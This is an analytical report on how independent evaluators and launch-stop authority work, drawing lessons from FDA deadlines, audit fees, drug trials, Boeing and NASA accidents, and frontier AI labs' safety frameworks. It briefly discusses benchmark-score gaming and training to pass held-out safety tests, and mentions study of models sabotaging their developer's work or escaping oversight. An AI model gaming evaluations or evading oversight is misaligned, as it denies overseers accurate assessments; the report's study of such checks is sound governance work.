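They tested several innocent explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, chemically or in how they worked. Adjusting for how many people used a drug didn't remove the effect in the American data. Drugs whose official deadline fell in December had no more adverse effects than the rest, which is evidence against the idea that companies timed risky applications to fall due in a busy month. This test separates the effect of the approval date from the characteristics of the drug better than anything in the earlier FDA studies.

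The estimates are still less solid than they look. In the strictest American comparison, the December effect narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold, although the European one clearly meets it. The analysis also counts a drug once for every disease it treats, which probably makes the results look more precise than they are. The size of the estimated increase has also changed between versions. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* relayed press coverage of an earlier draft, in which adverse effects doubled.

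In the same article, an FDA spokesperson says that nearly 40% of approvals came in December from the 1980s until 1992, compared with about 12% of approvals of entirely new drugs more recently. An even spread would put 8.3% in each month, so the December rush has shrunk a lot but not disappeared. Official deadlines, which fall throughout the year, may have weakened the unofficial year-end deadline.

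Koblitz (2020), in *Everyone's a Critic*, a post on a blog about FDA law, objects that an application passes through several layers of review, so the important safety judgements on a drug approved in December may date from October. She also points out that counting harms without benefits does little to show whether an approval was wrong. Cohen and colleagues concede the point about benefits but estimate that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year. They multiply 77 December drugs by 1,200 adverse-effect reports each, by 20%, and by the 7.6% of reports that involve a death. Because a report records a suspected cause rather than an established one, the estimate is a rough guess at best.

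### Do consulting fees make auditors lenient?

In 2001 American companies began to disclose how much they paid their auditors for audits and for other services. If consulting income makes auditors lenient, companies that buy a lot of consulting from their auditors should have worse accounts. Researchers cannot observe the quality of an audit directly, so their findings have depended on what they measured instead.

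Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, looked for signs that managers had massaged their profits. One was a profit just at or slightly above what analysts had forecast, which is another pile on the convenient side of a line. Another was the size of the company's discretionary accruals, the accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgement:

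discretionary accruals = actual accruals − accruals that a statistical model predicts for such a company

Both signs were stronger at companies that paid their auditor more for other services, and weaker at companies that paid more for the audit itself. But a company that is merging or reorganising needs more consulting and also has unusual accruals, whoever audits it. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, showed that the result depended on how researchers adjusted for a company's performance and measured the fees.

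DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence*, studied auditors' warnings that a client may not survive the year, which auditors control directly. They found no significant link between these warnings and consulting fees, audit fees or the total. The result fits Reynolds and Francis's finding that auditors were not more lenient toward their most important local clients. The study may also have missed a real effect, since *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* notes that such measures may lack the statistical power to detect one.

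Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts. They found no significant link between corrections and the fees companies paid their auditors for financial information systems design or internal audit, two of the services that Congress had banned. They found some link with fees for unspecified services. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned something useful about the business.

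A later study, *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality* by Biswas, Griffin and Lont, found that auditors issued fewer survival warnings to companies that paid them higher consulting fees around 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found the same relationship in Australia. These findings don't settle the dispute, because fewer warnings could mean that auditors kept quiet to protect their fees or that auditors who knew the client better raised fewer false alarms. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a record of which companies later failed.

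Consulting fees probably don't compromise the average audit very much, but an AI company choosing an outside evaluator can take only limited reassurance from this. Auditors follow detailed standards, and investors can sue them for a bad report. An AI evaluator that also sells the company training data has a similar conflict of interest but much weaker constraints. An average can also obscure a rare but serious failure, because one case like Enron among thousands of ordinary clients barely changes a regression's results.

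### Company-sponsored drug trials

The evidence on funding is stronger in medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It is a Cochrane review, so it followed the strict procedures of an international network that summarises medical research. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

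Yet the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the standard checks of trial quality, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The bias must enter elsewhere, for example in the choice of the comparison treatment, its dose, and which results to publish.

Part of the gap may arise because companies pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. But Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, found that when makers of antipsychotic drugs tested them against one another, the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of company-funded comparisons. Companies' expectations can't explain that result, because the three drugs can't all be better than each other.

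Selective publication adds to the effect. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 trials with what medical journals published. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A reader of the journals would have thought that nearly every trial had succeeded. The FDA had the full results only because companies had to register every trial and submit its results.

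An AI company's evaluation could also be careful but misleading. Its evaluators might grade every answer correctly but test only in English, or compare the new model's refusals with those of a rival model known for weak safeguards.

### Approval by people outside the team

The best-known evidence against separate approval comes from DORA, a research group at Google that surveys software teams. In its 2019 report, *Accelerate State of DevOps*, teams that needed approval from a senior manager or a change board before making significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be among the slowest and least reliable performers. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It recommends that colleagues review each other's code as they write it and that automatic tests catch problems that reviewers miss.

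These are surveys, so the same people describe both their approval process and their results. Poor results could also lead companies to adopt separate approval, because a company often creates a change board after a bad failure, and banks with fragile old systems have more reason to want one than a new web company does. DORA's measure of failure also counts changes that needed a quick repair, so one disastrous change in ten years would hardly affect it.

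Even so, the finding is plausible. A typical change board meets weekly, reads a form and asks whether somebody has tested the change, but does no testing itself. Under Aghion and Tirole's model of a busy superior, such a board would approve nearly everything, and everyone would still wait a week for approval. An evaluator who spends that week attacking the AI model is doing a different job, so DORA's results are evidence against adding another sign-off but are much less relevant to adding another test.

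*A Practical Experience with Independent Verification and Validation* (Page, McGarry and Card, 1984) is more relevant because outsiders did check the software. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory had a separate organisation check two medium-sized programs for controlling spacecraft from the ground, and compared them with two similar earlier projects on productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance. The separate checking did not help the development process or improve the product.

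With only two projects on each side, the comparison can't rule out a useful effect, and one difficult project could have decided the result. But it is one of the few attempts to measure the benefit of independent verification and validation, and the people who ran it had no obvious reason to want a poor result. The most likely explanation is that the laboratory's experienced developers had built similar programs many times and left little for outsiders to find. AI training teams are experienced too, but each new model can do things the last one couldn't, and the teams usually aren't experts in biological weapons.

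### Developers' scores and outsiders' scores

If developers skew their results, outsiders who test the same model should get different results. Sometimes they do, but the differences are hard to interpret.

In April 2025 Epoch AI, the research group that runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, tested OpenAI's newly released o3 and scored it at about 10%. OpenAI had announced a score of more than 25% the previous December. Epoch offered several explanations that don't involve cheating. OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, and the two tests used different sets of problems. The released model also differed from the version OpenAI had tested in December.

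Differences like these can easily produce a gap that large. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt and can identify a correct answer. With three attempts, it will succeed about 27% of the time, since 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Either figure could be reported honestly, but the 10% figure is the relevant one for a buyer who gets one attempt per question.

Earlier that month, Meta had advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, as it disclosed in the small print. That version ranked second, while the one people could download ranked around 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tried 27 private versions on the site before the release, so luck may have raised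 the advertised score.

Neither case shows that a company's evaluators misjudged a model. For a fair comparison, the company and the outsiders would have to test the same checkpoint on the same questions, with the same tools and number of attempts. If their results still differed, that would suggest a difference in grading or reporting. Even if the results agreed, the company might have picked the tests that suited it.

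Whether developers are tempted to raise or lower a score also depends on what the test measures. A company wants a high score in mathematics and a low one for helping to make weapons. A model looks less dangerous when it is given fewer attempts and weaker tools, so a developer's safety result is suspicious when an outside evaluator finds more capability in the same model.

### Time, pay and separation in a launch decision

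The case for protecting evaluators' time rests on firm evidence that deadlines change when decisions are made and weaker evidence that the affected decisions are worse. An FDA-style clock for evaluators is a sensible response because it has no downside when the training team finishes on time. Cohen and colleagues suggest reviewing rushed approvals again once the rush is over. An AI company could release a model to a few users first and widen access after the second review, as long as it hasn't published the model's weights.

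The contrast between audits and drug trials suggests that who chooses the question matters more than who pays. Clients pay their auditors but don't write the standards the auditors follow, and the effect of extra fees is hard to find. Drug companies pay for trials, design them and often decide what to publish, and the effect of their funding is clear. An AI company that can't avoid paying its evaluators should therefore at least let them choose the tests and publish the results.

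Separation looks most worthwhile when the evaluators run their own tests, have skills the training team lacks, and look for failures the company couldn't quickly reverse.

AI companies are unlikely to settle these questions with their own launch records. A company with six major launches a year would need more than 140 years to collect the roughly 860 cases needed to detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%. It could learn faster from smaller events, such as how often evaluators find a serious fault after what would have been their deadline.

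## Accident inquiries: evaluators who were overruled

Accident investigators can learn a lot from a single disaster by reading the emails and questioning the people who signed the approvals. They can see how evaluators who were formally separate lost their independence in practice.

DeAngelo's definition of audit quality covers finding a fault and reporting it. Preventing a bad launch also requires someone to act on the report. Evaluation can therefore fail in three ways: the evaluator doesn't know about the fault, knows but doesn't report it, or reports it and is overruled. All three happened at Boeing and its regulator, and at NASA before it lost the space shuttle *Columbia*.

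### How Boeing employees certified Boeing aircraft

The FAA, which certifies American airliners, delegates much of the checking because it has never had enough staff to do all of it. It once appointed individual engineers at manufacturers, who dealt directly with the agency. Since 2009 Boeing has instead held an Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company manages a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA.

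For each new aircraft, Boeing and the FAA agree on a plan that lists the regulations and the evidence Boeing will supply to show it complies with each. The FAA keeps some decisions and delegates the rest. Boeing's engineers run the tests and analyses, and a delegate checks and approves the results on the FAA's behalf. During the certification of the 737 MAX, Boeing paid the delegates and its managers reviewed their performance, so the delegates acted for the FAA but were not managerially or financially independent of Boeing.

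Many delegates lacked technical independence too. An internal Boeing presentation from November 2016, printed in a hearing record (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020), acknowledged that many also helped prepare the evidence Boeing submitted. It warned of conflict when the company asked delegates to both develop and approve a proposal, and advised managers to consider a reporting line separate from the aircraft programme.

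### The three failures at Boeing and the FAA

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft until they crashed, killing 346 people.

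*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of the certification. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the aircraft's stabiliser much further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee partly blamed the FAA, whose offices communicated poorly and asked too few questions.

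Boeing's delegates often knew more. The committee documented four cases in which it found no sign that they had passed important information to the FAA:

- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four delegates knew about the test.
- In 2013 a delegate agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training.
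- In 2016 a delegate raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, the problems that later contributed to both crashes.
- In 2017 and 2018 a delegate knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work.

The committee conceded that not all of this broke FAA rules, and that Boeing had no duty to disclose the simulator result. A delegate who had raised a concern with colleagues may have thought that was enough.

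After the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that its simulator assessments had not included combinations of failures leading to unwanted MCAS activation, or their combined effects in the cockpit. On the accident flights, the pilots faced several confusing warnings while MCAS pushed the nose down. Evaluators who chose their own tests might have tried that combination, although outsiders can share an industry's assumptions about pilots as easily as insiders can.

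The clearest cases of overruling involved other parts of Boeing's aircraft, unrelated to the cause of the crashes. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists on lightning protection for the 787. On the 737 MAX, an internal FAA safety board wanted the agency itself to decide whether the design gave enough protection against fragments from a broken engine, but FAA managers left the decision to Boeing's delegates. The managers had a plausible case. In a memo in the House hearing record, they argued that changing a proven control system could create new dangers, and they cited the board's own estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, which works out at about one in 3.4 billion flights.

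The specialists' position was still weak. Shepardson reported that in a late 2019 survey of FAA staff, many employees said companies would go to the agency's leaders or to Congress if staff hindered them. A government evaluator can therefore face much the same pressure as one employed by the company.

### What the 2016 survey found

The House committee reported that 39% of Boeing's delegates perceived undue pressure and 29% feared consequences for reporting it. Both figures come from the 2016 presentation, which covers 523 responses received by 28 November.

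The survey asked about "potential" undue pressure, a word the committee sometimes left out. Of the 39% who had encountered it, a fifth had done so once, about two thirds a few times, and the rest more often. Boeing's broad definition of undue pressure included giving a delegate too little time, looking for a delegate who would agree with management, and using salary decisions as a threat. Respondents named schedule pressure and heavy workloads among the causes. The presentation doesn't give the number of people Boeing asked, so readers can't tell whether people with complaints were more likely to respond.

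Boeing's then chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out to Congress that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure, but people can understand a procedure and still be afraid to use it. The FAA interviewed about 50 delegates around the same time and found no case of undue pressure that Boeing had left unaddressed. Either Boeing had dealt with the problems or the delegates were less forthcoming in an interview, and the presentation doesn't show which.

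A better survey followed in 2022. According to The Spokesman-Review, Boeing commissioned the Harvard professor Eugene Soltes to survey just over 1,000 engineers in the unit, and 71% responded. About 24% were concerned about retaliation. Soltes said that around 20% of employees at a typical large multinational report such fear, so Boeing's delegates may have been only slightly more afraid than employees at other large companies. Even that level of fear is a concern, because the delegates approve aircraft on the government's behalf. An AI company should assume that its in-house evaluators are at least as likely to fear retaliation as employees at a typical multinational.

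### The 2020 reforms and what followed

After the crashes, Boeing made its engineers report to the chief engineer and set up a safety organisation to review complaints of undue pressure, as it explained in written answers published by the U.S. House of Representatives. These changes moved engineers further from the managers responsible for schedules, but Boeing still employed everyone involved.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law gives the FAA a say in who may serve as a delegate, protects delegates' direct contact with the agency, and allows fines for managers who interfere with them. It also restricts the FAA from delegating decisions about new safety-critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them. Most of these provisions are meant to get delegates to speak up, while the last addresses the FAA's own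 lack of knowledge.

In 2021 the FAA began a broad review after some Boeing engineers again reported undue pressure, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. An expert panel required by the 2020 law (Fortune, 2024) reported in February 2024, a few weeks after a door panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and other employees on safety. It concluded that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings.

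In September 2025 the FAA proposed penalties against Boeing for a range of violations. They totalled about $3.1 million, a small fraction of the price of one aircraft. The FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to approve a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the delegate had found that the aircraft did not comply. Congress had outlawed such pressure about three years before the alleged incident. The FAA has nevertheless kept the delegation system. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years and returned some of the power to issue safety certificates for individual aircraft, which it had taken away after the crashes.

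### The safety staff of the space shuttle

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart during its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had struck shuttles for years, and NASA had come to accept the strikes as a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) rejected NASA's claim that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's space centres, so its budget determined how much checking it got and supported the checkers' jobs. Government auditors had criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA had not changed it.

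One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters. Before each launch he organised a safety review for headquarters while also advising the programme on safety, so he was partly assessing his own work. The safety staff couldn't do their own detailed analyses, so they had to approve the programme's work or argue against it in meetings where the programme nearly always had more information.

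Schedule pressure made this worse. NASA had set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for an important section of the International Space Station, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to it. (The managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room.) The board concluded that cost and schedule pressure could easily influence safety discussions without anyone intending it.

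All three failures occurred during the flight. Engineers studying the foam strike wanted pictures of the wing, but programme managers decided that pictures weren't needed, so nobody knew how badly the foam had damaged it. Safety staff knew about the strike and did not press the issue. Some of them probably agreed with the managers, so this is a less clear case of silence than the Boeing delegates'.

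### The independent technical authority

The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. It would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide whether to waive them. According to Spaceflight Now, it would also decide what counted as an anomaly. A programme that can relabel a fault as routine maintenance may never have to ask for a waiver. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told Warwick. The board also wanted headquarters to control and fund the shuttle's safety staff.

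In 2002, a task force had suggested that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" needed for a launch. The board thought the plan imperfect but agreed that independent checkers needed the power to halt preparations. Its own proposal went further, because controlling the requirements gives influence long before launch day, when stopping is most expensive.

NASA responded in 2003 by creating an engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests and analyses. By early 2005 it had also given selected engineers authority over particular technical subjects, under the agency's chief engineer. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator that April, later moved most of this authority to the engineering departments of the space centres, which brought the evaluators closer to the work. These engineers still answered through the centres and the chief engineer rather than the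 programmes, and their funding stayed separate from programme budgets.

A task group that reviewed NASA's preparations in 2005 found that the agency had met 12 of the board's 15 conditions for flying again. Seven members added a harsher assessment of NASA's leadership. They wrote that a series of optimistic launch dates had narrowed the engineers' choices, and that engineers would have approached the repairs differently had they known the shuttle would be grounded for two years. If they were right, the new structure had not removed schedule pressure.

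In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching *Discovery* until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its external tank. NASA Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. He argued that the foam threatened the shuttle more than the crew, who could shelter on the space station if the foam damaged the shuttle. Both men recorded their objections but did not try to block his decision, and *Discovery* flew safely in July.

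The two evaluators knew about the danger and spoke up, and Griffin, who overruled them, took public responsibility. But the evaluators could not stop the launch. The safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since a launch with a 5% chance of disaster would still succeed 19 times out of 20.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

These cases suggest different remedies for ignorance, silence and overruling.

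| Failure | Remedy | Equivalent at an AI company | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator did not know | A duty to disclose changes, and resources for independent tests | The training team reports every change since the tested checkpoint, and evaluators can inspect the training records | Everyone may share the same mistaken assumption |
| The evaluator knew and did not say | Pay, promotion and layoffs decided outside the programme, with a direct line to the regulator or board | Evaluators send findings to the board without the training team's approval | Colleagues can still punish someone informally |
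| The evaluator spoke up and someone overruled her | Control over requirements and waivers, or a veto | Evaluators set the pass marks, and only the chief executive can waive them, with written reasons | The person at the top may still choose badly |

Evaluators who lack information and evaluators who are overruled need different remedies. The FAA already had complete authority to stop the 737 MAX, but that was little use to officials who didn't know about the MCAS redesign. Better access to information would not have helped the FAA specialists whose managers had heard their objections and rejected them.

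Direct access to the board also works only if the directors respond. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, warned in 2018 that schedule pressure was harming quality and urged a pause in production. In February 2019 he wrote to every Boeing director, and by his account none replied. The second crash came less than three weeks later. The House committee found no evidence that the production problems he described caused either crash, but the directors could not have known that when they received his letter. A company could require its board to answer such warnings in writing before the next launch.

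### How often the same arrangements work

Accident inquiries follow disasters, so they can't show how often similar arrangements work. Boeing's delegates also approved many aircraft that flew safely, during some of the safest decades in aviation history. NASA flew dozens of successful shuttle missions between *Challenger* and *Columbia* with safety staff who depended on the programme for funding.

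Warnings also stand out more in hindsight. In 2015 a Boeing delegate asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing told Congress that this was one of "innumerable technical issues" raised during development. The answer is self-serving, but engineers on a large project do ask many worrying questions that turn out to have good answers.

Suppose 1% of launches end in disaster and evaluators objected before 90% of those disasters. If they also objected before 80% of the safe launches, a launch they objected to has a 1.1% chance of disaster, barely above average. If they objected before only 10% of the safe launches, the chance is about 8%. An accident inquiry can show how often evaluators objected before disasters, but not how often they objected before safe launches. An AI company could learn the second figure by recording every objection, including those before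 launches that went well.

The Columbia board also looked at some successes. The US Navy's reactor programme, which separates technical authority from programme management, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation, independently verifies that rockets are ready for US Air Force launches. The board reported that 2.9% of launches failed when Aerospace was involved, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches.

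These comparisons are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of independence. The Navy also trains its staff intensively and encourages dissent, and the Air Force may use more proven rockets or spend more on each launch. The board also picked organisations already known for safety and did not look for ones with equally independent checkers but poor records.

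## Who may stop a launch under AI labs' own rules and the law

When NASA's administrator overruled two senior safety officials in 2006, it was publicly clear that the decision was his. At an AI company, outsiders mostly have to learn who has the final say over a release from the company's frontier safety framework. This document describes which dangerous capabilities a developer of the most capable ("frontier") models tests for, what safeguards those capabilities require and, sometimes, who must approve a release. Companies began publishing these frameworks in 2023. Some laws now require them, but the companies still write most of the rules and can change them.

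### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) gives one of the clearest public descriptions of testing by people outside the training team. It distinguishes the tests that run throughout training from "assurance evaluations", which people outside the model development team run. These evaluators withhold the test questions from the development team and share only high-level findings. In its advice to developers, Google adds that assurance evaluations usually come at the end of a training run or another major milestone.

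A safety test is more reliable if the training team can't see its questions. Suppose a model answers 10% of the dangerous questions people might ask it, including 50 of the 500 in the test. If the training team sees those 50, it can train the model to refuse them. The model will then get a nearly perfect score, but it may still answer nearly 10% of the dangerous questions that weren't in the test.

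The results went to the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body that reviewed them and "made release decisions". This arrangement gave the evaluators some technical independence and took the decision away from the training team. But the card doesn't identify who managed or paid the evaluators, or who could overrule the council.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) no longer mentions assurance evaluations, held-out questions or the council. Specialists outside the development team still tried to make the model misbehave and passed on only high-level findings, and the company held "Ethics & Safety Reviews" before the release. For child safety, the model had to meet launch thresholds set by expert teams. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025) repeats the wording on outside specialists and launch thresholds. The company may simply have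 shortened its cards, but they no longer name the body that decides on a launch.

Google DeepMind's framework for the most severe risks became vaguer in the same way. Version 2.0, from February 2025, named three councils that might approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, names no councils. It requires an "appropriate governance function" to judge the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's capability levels. The same rule applies to high-risk internal uses of models that could greatly speed up AI research or escape human oversight.

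If a model has not reached any of these levels, the framework treats its risk as acceptable without that review. The people who measure the model's capabilities therefore determine whether anyone has to approve the release. American auditors similarly decide whether a client's conduct is serious enough to trigger their own duty to report it. After the first release, Google DeepMind repeats the full assessment only if a new version has gained capabilities that could undermine the case for its safety, so someone must again judge how much has changed between checkpoints.

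The governance function may also consider what rival models can already do. If a comparable public model has weaker safeguards, the extra risk from Google's model counts as low under the framework. This makes sense for a single release, but it works badly if every company does it. If five companies have equally dangerous models, each can conclude that its own adds almost no risk because the other four exist, although the world would be safer if all five withheld their models.

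Outside evaluators are not a required part of the process. In a report to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, Google wrote that it "may use" them when it needs their expertise.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has the strongest written stop authority of the big labs, and it belongs to a committee of directors.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, sets out the company's ordinary process. Staff test models for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. They report on what the model can do and, if it is dangerous enough, on whether the safeguards work. These reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across OpenAI. The group makes a recommendation, and then the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to launch. He can reject the recommendation, so the group cannot veto a launch.

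OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing when the company thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available, but it doesn't guarantee evaluators a minimum amount of time. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are stricter than Google's, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

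The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was a member when OpenAI created the committee in May 2024. He left that September, when OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit company controlled by a non-profit foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, obtained several commitments before they let this go ahead:

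- The committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards for release.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and receive its safety information.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

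These terms give the power to stop a launch to people who don't have to meet a sales target. They also make it harder for OpenAI to abolish the committee quietly, because two state officials have the terms in writing. But the separation is incomplete. At the time of the agreement, the foundation's other directors, including the committee's other members, also sat on the company's board.

The committee's real authority depends on what it knows. Its members are a few part-time directors who hear about each model mainly from the executives who want to launch it. Aghion and Tirole expect a superior in that position to approve most proposals unexamined. The committee could reduce this dependence by ordering its own tests or meeting evaluators without management present. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release. Outsiders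 therefore can't judge the committee's influence the way bank supervisors used to judge a reviewer's, by looking for cases where the review had changed something.

### Anthropic

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, could require the company to pause without anyone ordering it to. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability before adequate safeguards were ready.

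Anthropic also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer and kept it in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025. Under that version, the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model had reached a dangerous level and whether its safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. Neither body had to approve the launch. Like the head of a drug factory's quality unit, the officer had a formal say over release, but the officer worked for the chief executive and shared the decision with him.

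On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the unconditional commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, justifies the change by arguing that if one company stops to improve its safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to take the industry-wide measures alone.

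This change greatly reduced what an evaluator could achieve by reporting a problem. Under the old policy, if she showed that a model had reached a dangerous level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause or break its promise. Now her finding goes into a Risk Report, in which Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. Management can accept all her findings and still launch. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, as any company is.

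Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a pause by one of several similar companies might delay a dangerous capability by only a few months. But each of its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause. Anthropic recognises this problem and concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate.

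Other changes in 2026 strengthened the checks on Anthropic's reasoning. The company plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review the Risk Report for models that could automate or greatly accelerate Anthropic's research. Version 3.2, from 29 April, let the trust request an outside review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and required the company to brief the trust regularly (Anthropic, 2026). This is a step towards the Sarbanes-Oxley rule that directors, not executives, choose the auditor. However, Anthropic still proposes the candidates, and reviewers can criticise a Risk Report but can't block a launch.

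Anthropic also has employees who challenge its arguments that its models are safe. In 2025 its Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed a trial report on whether the models might sabotage the company's work, and Anthropic published the team's criticisms alongside an outside review. Publishing the criticisms makes them harder to ignore, although the team still depends on Anthropic for its pay.

In March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded policy on reporting violations and protecting the people who report them. Staff can also ask informally whether something might be a violation. But the scaling policy now has fewer firm commitments, so a launch that worries an evaluator is less likely to break a rule she could report.

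An earlier lapse by the company shows another limit of self-imposed rules. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, and the longer interval probably did improve the tests, but no outsider had a say in whether a three-day delay justified doubling the interval.

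### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

At Microsoft, the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to launch a model after receiving the test results and a recommendation. Microsoft's February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. The company's existing internal audit and board oversight also cover the framework.

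Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, from the same month, is unusually specific about who evaluators report to. If a model crosses a critical threshold, the evaluators tell the senior vice-president responsible for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and decide whether to launch. Including a security officer and a lawyer makes sense because the vice-president has an obvious interest in the launch.

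Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, left the decision to senior leaders. In it, Meta committed to withhold a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, and to stop developing one that reached "critical", until the company had reduced the risk. Meta has since published an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* counts the safety report for Meta's Muse Spark model among recent documents that describe thresholds, outside evaluations and the route to release much more explicitly than GPT-4-era reports did. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, controls a majority of its shareholder votes, so its directors would find it hard to overrule him.

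In August 2025, xAI planned to appoint "risk owners", each responsible for a particular danger such as cyberattacks. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), outside evaluators tested an early version of the checkpoint, mainly for catastrophic risks. If the model changed much before release, their results may not apply to the version people used.

| Company and rules | Who evaluates, and who receives the results | Who decides | Who can overrule | Left unsaid |
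|---|---|---|---|---|
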